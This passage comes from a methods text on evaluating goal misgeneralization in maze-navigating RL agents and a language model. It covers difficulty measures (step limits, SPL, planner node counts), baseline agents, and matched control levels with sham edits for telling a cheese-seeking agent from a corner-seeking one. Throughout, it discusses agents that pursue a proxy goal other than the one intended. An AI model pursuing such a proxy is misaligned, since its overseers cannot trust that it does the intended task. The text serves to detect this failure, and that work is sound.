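Most environments end an episode after a fixed number of steps, which makes long levels harder regardless of the agent's goal. For example, a mouse in a corridor might want the cheese but step backward 20% of the time. Each backward step uses up two steps, one to go back and one to recover the ground. With a limit of 60 steps, the mouse almost always reaches cheese 4 steps away but reaches cheese 40 steps away only 33% of the time.

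Arghal and colleagues set the limit at 1.5 times the optimal path length, to filter out episodes in which the agent was stuck moving back and forth. A limit that scales with path length is fairer, but it doesn't make all distances equally hard. The same mouse now succeeds 67% of the time when the cheese is 4 steps away and the limit is 6, and 33% of the time when the cheese is 40 steps away and the limit is 60. If it steps backward only 10% of the time, the order reverses, with 89% success at the short distance and 97% at the long one. The limit allows one backward step at the short distance and ten at the long one, where the share of backward steps tends to stay closer to its average.

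A generous step limit avoids most of this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow 128 steps and note that no shortest path on their grid can be longer than that. The tester can also save the agent's whole path and apply several limits afterward to see whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

### Success weighted by path length

Robot-navigation researchers usually combine success and efficiency in a single score, success weighted by path length, or SPL. Anderson and colleagues define it over N episodes as

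SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the shortest path length and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that succeeds in half its episodes, always by the shortest path, scores 0.5. An agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary also scores 0.5, and one that succeeds half the time and walks twice as far scores 0.25.

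SPL uses the shortest path only to score the efficiency of successful episodes. It does not fully correct for difficulty, because the success term S still drops whenever a level gets harder.

Even the efficiency term is not comparable across distances. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) warns that an agent must follow a short path strictly to score well, while a long path allows large deviations, so SPL cannot be used to compare groups of episodes with very different optimal path lengths. In a maze, one wrong step adds two steps to the route, which gives an SPL of 4/6 = 0.67 on a 4-step route and 40/42 = 0.95 on a 40-step route. The paper also notes that all failures score 0, whether the agent nearly arrived or never moved. In a goal test, a mouse that walks directly to the corner therefore gets the same score as one stuck against a wall.

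Anderson and colleagues also recommend that the agent signal with a special action when it has finished, because otherwise an agent that reaches the goal by accident counts as successful. The cheese mazes have no such action, so a corner-seeking mouse that runs into cheese on its shortest route to the corner gets an SPL of 1 for the cheese.

### What path length leaves out

Two routes of 12 steps can differ greatly in how easy they are to find. In an open grid, a mouse has 924 shortest routes to a cell six rows down and six columns across, and for most of the way two of its four moves bring it closer. In a winding corridor of the same length, it has one route, and only one of the four moves brings it closer at each cell. A mouse moving at random would therefore make progress about twice as often in the open grid.

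The simplest structural measure is wall density, the share of cells that are walls, but some papers define it differently. Arghal and colleagues use a scale from 0 for a fully open grid to 1 for a maze without loops, so a grid at 0.25 on their scale is not comparable to the mazes in Cheese in the Corner, where about a quarter of the cells are walls. In Arghal and colleagues' experiments, the language model's accuracy fell more consistently with increasing grid size and wall density than with increasing distance to the goal.

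The number of walls is also a poor measure of how they are arranged. Dennis and colleagues tested agents trained on randomly placed blocks. The agents did well when only the number of blocks changed, but solved none of the trials in two hand-designed mazes. Those mazes also had much longer routes, so path length may explain part of the failure.

Several other counts describe the arrangement more directly:

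- **Junctions** are open cells with three or more open neighbors, where the agent has to choose a way.
- **Dead ends** are open cells with only one open neighbor. Those near the shortest route matter most.
- **The detour ratio** is the length of the shortest path divided by the direct distance. Organizers of the Habitat 2020 navigation challenge, as Batra and colleagues describe, required a ratio of at least 1.05 to rule out easy episodes.

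Hazards need a separate count, because a jump over an enemy adds no more to path length than a step on flat ground. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked cells but can never pull them. *PACE* (2026) notes that a single box pushed into a corner can make a Sokoban level permanently unsolvable, whereas every mistake in a sliding-tile puzzle is reversible. Two Sokoban levels with equally long solutions may therefore allow very different numbers of errors. A tester can count the steps on the shortest route at which one wrong action would end the episode or make the goal unreachable.

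### Tasks with several stages

If the agent has to do several things in order, the distance to the final object doesn't measure the length of the task. Arghal and colleagues built a grid where the agent must fetch a key to open a locked door in its way. Breadth-first search still works if each state records the agent's cell and whether the agent has the key. This doubles the number of states, and the shortest path through them includes the trip to the key.

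Keys and Chests is harder to solve because the best order depends on the layout. The mouse may do better to make a short detour for a second key before it opens the first chest. If it opens m chests after s₁, s₂, …, s_m steps, its return is

γ^(s₁−1) + γ^(s₂−1) + … + γ^(s_m−1)

Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed the best return by trying every sensible order of collecting keys and opening chests. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, the mouse can open at most three chests. It can collect the keys in 6 orders, choose and order three chests in 720 ways, and interleave keys and chests in 5 ways so that it always has a key when it needs one. That gives 6 × 720 × 5 = 21,600 sequences, and the count is the same with 10 keys and 3 chests.

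For each sequence, they added up the shortest distances from one object to the next, using the Floyd–Warshall table, and ignored anything past step 128. The mouse may pass over another key or chest on the way, which changes the order. They show that this can only raise the return and that the actual order is also among the 21,600 sequences, so the highest value is the true maximum. The method is practical because there are few objects. With 10 keys and 10 chests, the same formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ sequences.

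### Planner effort

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that solves a level. It gives two more measures of difficulty. Planner success is how often the planner solves the level, or a batch of similar levels, within a fixed limit on time or memory. Nodes expanded is the number of states from which the planner generated possible next moves before it found a solution.

The two kinds of measure can diverge because the number of possible action sequences grows as b^d, where b is the number of choices at each state (the branching factor) and d is the solution length. A puzzle with 2 choices and a 20-step solution has as many sequences as one with 4 choices and a 10-step solution, about a million each. In the search problems benchmarked in *Navigating the Labyrinth* (2024), solution length grew linearly with difficulty level, while A* computing time grew exponentially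 for most problem types. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), Tower of Hanoi offers only a few moves at each state but takes exponentially many moves to solve, whereas River Crossing is hard because of the number of choices.

In a plain maze, the planner can skip cells it has already visited, so its effort cannot exceed the number of open cells. Even there, levels with the same path length can differ. Compare a straight corridor, with the cheese 12 steps from the mouse, to this maze, where M is the mouse, C the cheese and # a wall:

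```
. . . . .
. # # # .
# # # # .
C # . . M
. # # # .
. # # # .
. # # # .
. . . . .
```

The shortest route is also 12 steps long, and it goes down, along the bottom and up to the cheese. The cheese is only 4 cells from the mouse in a straight line, so the Manhattan estimate is far too low. A* explores the short corridor to the left, where g + h is 4, and the whole upper corridor, where g + h never exceeds 10, before it returns a route of length 12. It expands all 23 open cells, compared with 13 in the straight corridor. A planner limited to expanding 15 cells would solve the straight corridor but fail here.

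*Towards Objective Metrics for Procedurally Generated Video Game Levels* (2022) scores generated mazes and Super Mario levels by dividing the number of nodes A* expands off the optimal path by the number of reachable states. The score is 0 for the corridor and 10/23 = 0.43 for the branching maze.

Other level generators use planners in similar ways. *NeSIG* (2023), a system that learns to generate planning problems, measures difficulty as the number of nodes A* expands, and assigns 100 million to problems still unsolved after 30 minutes. A few of these placeholder values can dominate an average, so a tester who copies the method should compare levels by rank or median. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) also rates puzzles by the number of states its solver expands. *PACE* uses a solver to keep only Sokoban levels whose optimal solution length suits the agent's decision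 budget.

A planner with a fixed budget solves levels up to a certain difficulty and fails on harder ones, and a bigger budget raises that threshold surprisingly little. *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (2021) took a 210-step solution to a very hard puzzle and started planners from positions progressively further from its end. Solving time grew exponentially with the number of remaining steps. With a two-hour limit, roughly 20 years of progress in planning software added fewer than 30 steps to the plans that planners could find. Planner success therefore separates levels well only near the threshold, so a tester needs a budget at which the planner solves some of the test levels but not all.

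Measured difficulty also depends on the planner. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) compared a search guided by a neural network with LAMA, a general-purpose planner, on computer-generated Sokoban levels. The guided search expanded far fewer nodes on most levels but far more on the hardest few. A level's difficulty rank can change with the planner, so it is worth running two. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) also uses a second planner to check the software. On 120 problems, A* never returned a shorter plan than the one breadth-first search had reported as optimal. A shorter plan would have meant that at least one of the programs was wrong. The same paper treats plan length and search effort as related but not equivalent measures.

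### Which measure suits which agent

People and computers find different puzzles hard. *Difficulty Rating of Sokoban Puzzle* (Jarušek and Pelánek, 2010) used records of 785 hours of people solving Sokoban. According to the summary in *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion*, difficulty was only weakly related to solution length (r = 0.30) and not significantly related to the size of the state space (r = −0.11). It was much more strongly related to a measure of how far a puzzle splits into separate subproblems (ρ = 0.82) and to a model of a person wandering through the possible states (r = 0.76). In a study of three puzzles including Sokoban, Jarušek and Pelánek also found large differences in difficulty that static measures such as solution length did not easily capture.

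The evidence on AI systems is similar. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, the number of required moves explained only 9% of the variation in solve rate, while how much a standard program could compress the sequence of moves explained 39%. The puzzles had many kinds of rules, so path length may predict difficulty better in a set of mazes that all work the same way.

For a network that maps a picture to a move in one pass, like the maze agents in this literature, path length determines the maximum score, and junctions, dead ends and wall density are reasonable candidates for predicting mistakes. Node counts from a planner such as A* are less directly relevant, because such a network need not search the way A* does. They suit agents that do search, such as a program that plans ahead or a language model that writes out possible routes and rejects some before it moves.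 An agent that sees only part of the maze uses up steps in dead ends, so the tester should count the steps a simple exploration rule takes with the same limited view. Where it is unclear how an agent works, it is safer to report path length with at least one measure of layout or planner effort and check whether the conclusion about the agent's goal holds under both.

The tester has to compute these numbers for every candidate goal. If the top-left cell of the branching maze is also the corner that the proxy goal refers to, the results are:

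| Level and goal | Optimal path length | Best return at γ = 0.99 | Detour ratio | Cells A* expands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, cheese | 12 | 0.895 | 1 | 13 |
| Branching maze, cheese | 12 | 0.895 | 3 | 23 |
| Branching maze, corner | 7 | 0.941 | 1 | 8 to 10, depending on how A* breaks ties |

The corner is easier than the cheese on every measure. A mouse that goes up at the start may be heading for the corner, or it may want the cheese and not have noticed that the upper corridor stops just short of it. A cheese-seeking mouse that follows that corridor to its end and turns back reaches the cheese on step 28. A limit of 128 steps leaves ample time for that, but a limit of 1.5 times the optimal path length ends the episode at step 18, so the results show a mouse that passed through the corner and never reached the cheese.

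## Measuring difficulty and chance with baseline agents

A planner works from an exact map of the level, while the agent under test gets a small picture or a stack of grids, chooses from the environment's actions, and has to finish before the step limit. A baseline agent is a second agent that the tester runs through the same levels with the same input, actions and limit. Its results therefore reflect obstacles that path length leaves out, such as a doorway one pixel wide. They also show how often an agent not looking for the cheese ends up on it anyway. But a baseline agent has its own habits, which can mislead the tester.

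### Random actions

The simplest baseline picks a random action at every step. It has no goal and needs no training, and its success rate measures how often an agent succeeds by chance within the step limit.

A random policy measures a maze's difficulty more fairly if it draws only from the actions that work there. The environments used in the 2022 maze experiments offer 15 actions, but only four do anything in the maze, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that trained agents soon use only those four. A policy that draws evenly from all 15 tries to move on about 4 steps in 15, so it gets about 133 attempts within a 500-step limit.

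The random agent should also go through the same scoring code as the tested agent, because chance performance may not score zero. In *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through behavioral experiments, a script that pressed a random valid key on every trial ran ten times per task and averaged 31.31 on the overall score over 100 sessions. An earlier run had shown that random key presses met several criteria too easily, so the experimenters tightened two, dropped one and replaced another.

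Random play sometimes beats a more sophisticated system. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used six early games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments for AI agents. On the private games, a random agent solved six levels, while a baseline built on a language model solved five. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the finished benchmark guards against this by requiring that random play not beat any level within 50,000 steps, or any level beyond the tutorials within 1,000,000 steps.

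Using a random agent to measure difficulty exaggerates the effect of distance. If a mouse starts at the closed end of a corridor, with the cheese d steps away, and picks evenly among four moves, it needs 2d(d + 1) steps on average to reach the cheese. That is 40 steps for cheese 4 cells away, 312 for 12 cells and 1,200 for 24. Doubling the distance doubles the time for a mouse that heads straight for the cheese, but takes a random one about four times as long. With a limit of 128 steps, the random mouse usually fails at 12 cells and almost always at 24, so both levels look hard even though a trained mouse could solve either.

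The effect of random actions also depends on the environment. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a random agent in Minecraft would hardly affect its surroundings, while in other environments random actions could do great damage. In a goal test, placing an enemy near the start can greatly lower a random agent's score without making the coin much harder to reach for an agent that has learned to jump.

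### Goal-agnostic explorers

A random walker spends most of its time in cells it has already visited, so a goal-agnostic agent that navigates the level competently gives a better estimate of chance. One way to build such an agent is to train the tested agent's network on the same levels, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar places instead of the cheese. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), agents trained with this kind of reward in a 3D Doom environment explored significantly more rooms than a random agent.

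*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) comes closest to what a maze test needs, because it used Procgen Maze, the game that Langosco and colleagues adapted. Its agents learned to spread their visits as evenly as possible over the states of a level. After training on 200 levels, their exploration score was 1.7% lower on unseen levels than on training levels, compared with a 38.8% gap for agents trained on the game's own reward. An explorer's result on an edited level is therefore less likely than a reward-trained agent's to reflect unfamiliarity with the level. The experimenters also compared the explorers' training scores with those of a hand-designed, nearly optimal exploration policy. This check is worth copying, because an explorer that never learned to explore would make every level look hard.

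A scripted explorer needs no training. The one in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* keeps a graph of the states it has visited and favors actions it has not yet tried. It solved 19 levels across the six games within 4,000 interactions, compared with nine for the random agent.

An explorer trained in the cheese mazes has a reason to avoid the cheese, because touching it ends the episode and stops the explorer from finding new places. The tester can let the explorer walk over the cheese without ending the episode, and record the step at which it first enters the cheese's cell.

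The same precaution applies to an agent trained on an unrelated reward, such as reaching a tile of a new color that the generator places at random. This agent walks directly to its target, as the tested agent does, whereas an explorer sweeps the level. If both baselines lead to the same conclusion about an edit, that conclusion probably doesn't depend on how the baseline moves.

### Agents that cannot detect the object

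Robot-navigation researchers often train a "blind" agent. In *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019), this agent learns the same way as the sighted agent but always receives the same image. Its score shows how much an agent can achieve from the structure of the environment alone. In a narrow, straight corridor that leads to the target, the blind and sighted agents should perform about equally well.

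A goal test needs a baseline agent that sees everything except the object. In Cheese in the Corner, the tester would train the network with the cheese's grid set to zeros and leave the walls and the mouse in place. If this agent reaches the cheese almost as often as the agent that can see it, success in those levels is little evidence of whether the sighted agent uses the cheese at all.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, ran this kind of experiment on robots that follow written instructions. They trained a policy on camera images without the instructions. On 24 tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, against 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions. In three of the four subsets of another benchmark, LIBERO, each scene goes with a single task, and the policy without instructions scored between 86.0% and 99.6%. In the fourth, the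 same scene can call for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, so only this subset can show whether a policy follows its instructions. There the policy without instructions scored 9.8% and the model trained with instructions scored 97.4%.

Tests on ordinary robot policies suggest that this is a real concern. When *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) asked for a different object that was also in view, every policy it evaluated mostly went to the original object and picked it up.

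A variant that needs no extra training hides the object from the tested agent itself. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot policy still made the grasping motion at the target object's usual place when the object was gone. Ramanauskas and Şimşek made both objects invisible to agents trained on a yellow line. Some of these agents still reached an object in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random agent. They evidently have some way of searching, though the experimenters don't know what it is. However, the empty input may be unfamiliar to the tested agent, whereas an agent trained without the object has had time to get used to it.

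### Reference agents and the best achievable score

A reference agent shows what an agent can achieve when it pursues the intended goal. The tester trains it with the same kind of network and for the same number of steps as the tested agent, but on distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy goal is not rewarded.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues evaluated their agents on batches of 256 levels, some of them unsolvable. They took the return of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the highest they could expect. An agent that scores far below this is missing reward that a network of its kind can get.

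Unsolvable levels can also bias a comparison. In Cheese in the Corner, where each cell is a wall with probability 25%, cheese in the top-left corner has two neighboring cells, and both are walls in 0.25² = 6.25% of levels. Cheese in the interior has four neighbors, and all of them are walls in 0.4% of levels. Larger walled-off areas make more levels unsolvable in both cases. Moving the cheese out of the corner therefore tends to make more levels solvable, which alone could raise the score of a mouse that always seeks the cheese.

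In other environments the share of unsolvable levels is far higher. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) generated problems that pair a level with a task, and counted a problem as solvable if the agent could reach the objects the task requires. Only 3–4% of the problems were solvable when the generator drew levels and tasks independently, compared with around 85% when it chose the task to suit the level. A perfect agent would therefore fail more than 95% of the independently drawn problems.

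A search algorithm can identify unsolvable levels exactly, so a tester with access to the map should use one. The reference agent adds an estimate of how much a network of this kind learns in this much training. Suppose the best possible average return on a set of levels is 0.95, the reference agent gets 0.88 and the tested agent gets 0.50. The 0.07 gap between the best possible return and the reference agent's return is due to difficulty that the reference agent could not overcome. The 0.38 gap between the two agents is still unexplained. A solvable level on which the reference agent fails is poor evidence about the tested agent's goal.

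Shah and colleagues' definition of capability suggests another way to build a reference agent. The tester copies the tested agent and briefly trains the copy on distinguishing levels. If the copy then reaches the cheese reliably, the original was capable of the intended goal in their sense.

### Comparing results before and after an edit

The tester runs the goal-agnostic agent on the original and the edited levels and counts how often it reaches the object. The numbers in this table are invented, and the explorer is assumed to reach the cheese in 40% of levels before the edit:

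| Explorer after the edit | Tested agent, before and after | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95%, then 60% | The edit probably left difficulty alone, so the drop needs another explanation |
| 15% | 95%, then 60% | The cheese is harder to reach, which may account for some or all of the drop |
| 70% | 30%, then 60% | The layout leads to the cheese, so the rise says little about the goal |

The comparison in the first row does not test visibility. An explorer that ignores the cheese will cross the cheese's cell just as often if the cheese has faded into the background, so the tested agent may be unable to detect the cheese even if the explorer's rates before and after the edit are equal. The tester also has to count arrivals at the corner, because the difficulty of reaching it can change separately.

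Checking that the explorer succeeds "equally often" on both sides requires a margin for the difference between the two success rates. With 1,000 separate episodes on each side and a success rate of 40%, that difference has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. A gap of 4 points could then be noise, and a real change of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Using the same layouts on both sides usually reduces the noise. If the explorer's rate does change and the levels are hard to match, a tester can sometimes subtract the change in a baseline's rate from the change in the tested agent's rate.

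### Correcting for accidental contact

An agent walking to one object may cross another on the way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek put the rate of these accidental crossings in their maze at about 20%.

A simple model turns that figure into a correction. Let w be the share of runs in which the agent heads for object A, and suppose it heads for object B in all other runs. When it heads for A, it reaches A first 80% of the time. When it heads for B, it stumbles on A first 20% of the time. The share of runs in which it reaches A first is

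p = 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w

Solving for w gives

w = (p − 0.2) / 0.6

An agent that reaches the gem first in 65% of runs therefore headed for it in 0.45/0.6 = 75% of them. Scores of 20%, 50% and 80% become 0%, 50% and 100%. The formula has the same form as the human-normalized score for Atari games, which *Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity* (2022) gives as (agent − random)/(human − random), with the random score as the floor and the human score as the ceiling.

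The correction rests on several assumptions:

- **Accidents are equally common in both directions.** If the agent steps on B in a share a of its walks to A, and on A in a share b of its walks to B, the formula becomes w = (p − b)/(1 − a − b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a score of 65% corresponds to 79% instead of 75%.
- **The visible object neither attracts nor repels an agent that is heading for the other one.** The 20% comes from an object the agent couldn't see. If the agent steers around the other object, as some agents trained on a red line may have done, p can exceed 80% and the formula gives a w above 1.
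- **The agent picks one object and sticks with it.** An agent that always takes the nearer object will score about 50% if the tester places both by the same rule, and the formula cannot distinguish it from an agent that picks its target by a coin flip.
- **The agent reaches one of the objects in every run.** Runs that end with neither need a separate count.

The 20% accident rate also comes from one small maze. Applying the formula to the 89% that Langosco and colleagues reported, from boards of up to 25×25 squares, would give an impossible 115%. In a new environment, the tester has to hide an object and measure the accident rate again. Rescaling magnifies noise too. With 1,000 test levels, a score of 65% has a standard error of 1.5 points, which becomes 2.5 points after dividing by 0.6, not counting any error in the 20% itself.

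Language-model agents need the same correction. Arghal and colleagues built a grid with two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent that took each route equally often and always reached the goal would pick it up in 50%, but a model may favor one route for reasons unrelated to the key. The researchers also ran the same grid without the key. The right baseline would be the share of those runs that crossed the cell that held the key in the first grid, but their comparison of the two grids doesn't include it.

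### When a baseline misleads

A baseline can be too weak to measure difficulty, because an agent that fails nearly everywhere will have similar scores before and after any edit. In *Navigation Agents for the Visually Impaired* (2019), a sidewalk-navigation agent trained without images did worse than a random walk, while every model with images succeeded in more than 55% of attempts on average. But in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), a trained blind agent was considerably more efficient than a scripted wall-follower that was always given the correct direction to turn, left or right, and had an SPL of 46%. A tester should therefore compare a new baseline with random actions and a scripted explorer before relying on it.

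If a baseline nearly always succeeds, its success rate cannot show that a level has become easier. In the 5×5 maze, even a random agent usually reaches an object before the 500-step limit, so its success rate barely distinguishes it from a trained agent. Step counts do distinguish them, since the random agent takes 96 steps and a trained agent takes 4. The tester can record steps instead of success, or shorten the limit until the baseline succeeds in roughly half the levels. Mean step counts can mislead, however. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that an agent that performs well in most levels and gets stuck in the rest could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4, although they rarely saw this happen.

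Some baseline agents may behave as if they had the proxy goal. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments and found that this objective often aligned closely with the reward the games' designers had written. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, an agent without any reward from the game learned to cross more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario. New scenery in such games lies mostly to the right, so a curious agent in CoinRun might run right just as an agent with the proxy goal does. A tester who used the curious agent as a baseline would then mistake pursuit of "go right" for chance behavior.

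An agent trained without the cheese's grid can have the same problem. If the cheese was always in the corner during training, the agent's best strategy is to walk to the corner, so it learns to do only that. It then illustrates the proxy goal but is not a goal-agnostic baseline. The tester can check for this by scoring the baseline on every candidate goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their tested agents this way, with a proxy reward of +1 the first time the mouse reaches the corner. A baseline that reaches the corner much more often than other cells at the same distance is not neutral.

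A reference agent trained on distinguishing levels has seen many levels like the edited ones, while the tested agent may be seeing its first, so the gap in their performance can reflect experience as well as goals. The reference agent can also be unfamiliar with the original levels. In Keys and Chests, agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did badly on levels with few keys and many chests. A tester who ran them on both kinds would see a large improvement after the edit and might conclude that the edit had made the task easier. In the two cheese environments, agents trained only on distinguishing levels did well on both kinds. Where such agents don't do well on both, training the reference agent on a mixture should help.

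A baseline trained on the exact test levels can memorize them. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), maze agents without sensors reached the goal by memorizing a sequence of actions, and failed completely when started from a slightly different point. The generator should therefore produce new levels for the test, even when the baseline cannot see the object.

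## Building matched and yoked control levels

To isolate the effect of moving the cheese, the tester has to build a matched control level. This level has the same difficulty, visibility and layout as the test level, as measured by pixel counts, planners and baseline agents, but does not include the change under test.

### A matched pair in the cheese maze

If both levels keep the same walls and starting cell, the tester only has to find a second place for the cheese that is as hard to reach as the first. The diagram shows a 7×7 layout with 12 walls. M is the mouse, # is a wall, and each number is the fewest steps from the mouse to that cell, calculated with breadth-first search.

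```
7 6 5 4 3 # 5
6 # 6 # 2 3 4
5 4 # M 1 # 5
# 3 2 1 # 5 6
5 4 # 2 3 4 #
6 # 4 3 # 5 6
7 6 5 # 7 6 7
```

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Take a training level, with the cheese in the top-left corner, and fix its walls and starting cell.
2. List the open cells other than the start. Here there are 36.
3. Keep the cells with the same path length as the corner. The corner is 7 steps away, and so are three cells in the bottom row: the first, the fifth and the seventh.
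4. Drop any cell where the cheese would block the way to the corner or would be harder to detect in the agent's input.
5. Pick one of the remaining cells at random and move the cheese there. This is the test level.
6. Leave the cheese in the corner in the control level, and make a sham edit there instead (an edit of the same kind and size that touches nothing any candidate goal refers to).
7. Verify the pair: recompute the path lengths to the cheese and to the corner, compare the two input arrays cell by cell, and run a goal-agnostic baseline agent through both levels.

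The blocking check in step 4 is unnecessary when the path lengths match exactly. Every cell on a shortest route to the corner is closer to the mouse than the corner is, so cheese as far away as the corner cannot lie on such a route. The check matters when the tester allows the path lengths to differ slightly. For example, the cell to the right of the corner is 6 steps from the mouse, one fewer than the corner, and lies on one of the two shortest routes to the corner. A corner-seeking mouse that came along the top row would accidentally collect any cheese there.

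Cells at equal path length can still differ in other ways. The corner and the first and seventh cells of the bottom row each have two shortest routes, while the fifth cell has only one. The corner is 3.6 cells from the mouse in a straight line, the fifth cell is 4.1 and the other two are 5. Straight-line distance helped predict the behavior of the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, so a tester might want to match it. But if the tester requires the same number of routes and a straight-line distance within half a cell, no candidate in this layout qualifies. The tester therefore has to decide in advance which measures must match in every pair and which only have to balance out over many layouts.

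The random choice in step 5 is for the second group. A tester who picks cells by eye may favor ones that look fair to a person, such as cells in open ground, and so introduce a new difference with every edit. Using many layouts with one test cell each is also better than using a few layouts with many, because results from the same layout tend to be similar. Some layouts will have no candidate cell, and the tester should report how many, since the remaining layouts are probably more open than average.

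In the example, the mouse can start toward the corner by going down or right, but for all three candidates it must start by going down. A mouse that goes down first may therefore be heading for either goal. The tester should record which place the mouse reaches, or find the cell where the routes diverge, rather than rely on the first move.

### What a sham edit is for

Moving the cheese changes two cells of the input, one from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. A network might react to such a change whatever the two cells represent. The sham edit shows how much behavior changes after a harmless edit of the same size.

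Cheese in the Corner has no inert object to move, so the closest substitute is a wall. In the layout above, the tester can move the wall in the top row one cell to the right, into the top-right corner. That corner was a dead end, and the newly opened cell shortens no route, so every other number in the diagram stays the same. Most wall moves change some path lengths, which is why the lengths need recomputing.

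The tester then has an unedited level, a sham-edited level and a test level. Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese in 95% of unedited levels, 94% of sham-edited levels and 60% of test levels. Small edits alone evidently do not disturb it. If it reached the cheese in only 65% of sham-edited levels, it would be sensitive to almost any change, and the 60% would be little evidence of how the cheese affects it.

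One training method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used creates new levels with similar edits. It makes 12 small edits to a level, each removing a wall, adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting cell, and it never moves the cheese. A tester could use this editor to make sham edits but would have to filter the output because, as the researchers note, an added wall can block the route to the cheese and a new starting cell changes every path length. They also describe an edit that moves the cheese to a random cell, and point out that this cell may be the corner. A tester using this edit has to remove those cases because they don't change the feature being tested.

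Arghal and colleagues used a control with the same purpose on a language model. They ran GPT-OSS-20B on pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied internal activations from one run into the other to see whether the model's next move would change. Copying one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts, while copying all layers always did. Copying all layers might have changed the move only because such a large intervention disrupted the model, so they also tested pairs in which both grids called for the same move. In those pairs, the move stayed the same in all 144 cases.

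Their main pairs included only grids on which the model moved optimally in both versions, so that a lack of skill could not explain the results. That filter suited a question about activations, but in a goal test it would remove the levels in which the edit changed the agent's behavior. A tester can filter levels by what a planner or a reference agent does, but not by what the tested agent does.

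### One layout with 122 cheese positions

A tester can also keep the walls and start fixed and try every cheese position, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did to map "blind spots". They excluded only the walls and the start, which left 122 levels and implies that the layout had 46 walls, or 27% of the cells. They ran each trained agent for 512 steps per level and colored each cheese position by the average return. Agents trained with more advanced methods, or with more distinguishing levels in training, did well over a larger part of the map.

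The map holds layout and visibility constant but not path length. To make matched comparisons, the tester can group the 122 cells by the number of steps from the mouse and compare cells within each group. If the agent fails at one cell but succeeds at others the same number of steps away, that is a better sign of a gap in what it pursues than a cluster of failures in a far corner. The groups are small, though, averaging about five cells each if path lengths run up to 25 steps.

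Dark cells are also based on less data than bright ones. Episodes last up to 128 steps, so 512 steps contain only four episodes if the mouse never reaches the cheese, but about 42 if it takes 12 steps each time. A mouse that reaches the cheese in 53% of episodes would still fail four times in a row 5% of the time. The maps also show only the first of eight training seeds for each method. They are useful for finding positions to test more closely, but are a poor basis for judging any one position.

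### Difficulty in the language-model grids

Arghal and colleagues applied the same logic to whole levels. They first measured how the performance of GPT-OSS-20B depended on difficulty, then changed the grids in ways that should not affect difficulty. They gave the model each grid as text with numbered rows and columns, and an explanation of the symbols. They prompted it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time. They kept its reasoning effort low because at higher effort it did not finish reasoning about large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens.

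They used five grid sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities, from 0 (fully open) to 1 (no loops). For each of the 30 combinations, they generated 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each, for a total of 300 grids and 3,000 runs. The main score was per-action accuracy, the share of moves that lie on a shortest route from the agent's current position. The figures below come from the runs for which they also decoded the model's internal picture of the grid. Figures for each size are averaged over densities, and figures for each density are averaged over sizes.

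| Grid size | Accuracy | Wall density | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 0.2 | 94.5% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 0.4 | 88.9% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 0.6 | 87.3% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| | | 1.0 | 66.6% |

The model's choices also became more varied and less like an optimal agent's as grid size and density rose. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with distance to the goal up to 20 steps and became noisy beyond that. With size and density held constant, distance had a significant effect only in the larger grids.

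Part of the decline with density comes from the scoring. Random moves score nearly 50% in open grids, where two of the four moves are usually optimal, and 25% in mazes without loops, where only one is. An agent with only a rough idea of the goal's direction can therefore score very well in open grids but only moderately in mazes. The drop from 84.4% to 66.6% in the last step of the table is still large enough to suggest that mazes without loops are harder for the model.

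### Four transformations that keep difficulty the same

Next, the researchers made four variants of each grid by reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, swapping the start and goal, or transposing it (exchanging rows and columns). All four transformations preserve the grid's size, density and optimal path length. The researchers compared each original with its variants using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance. With 300 pairs for each transformation, no metric differed significantly. The p-values for success rate ranged from 0.311 (rotation) to 0.949 (transposition), and those for accuracy ranged from 0.179 (start–goal swap) to 0.838 (rotation).

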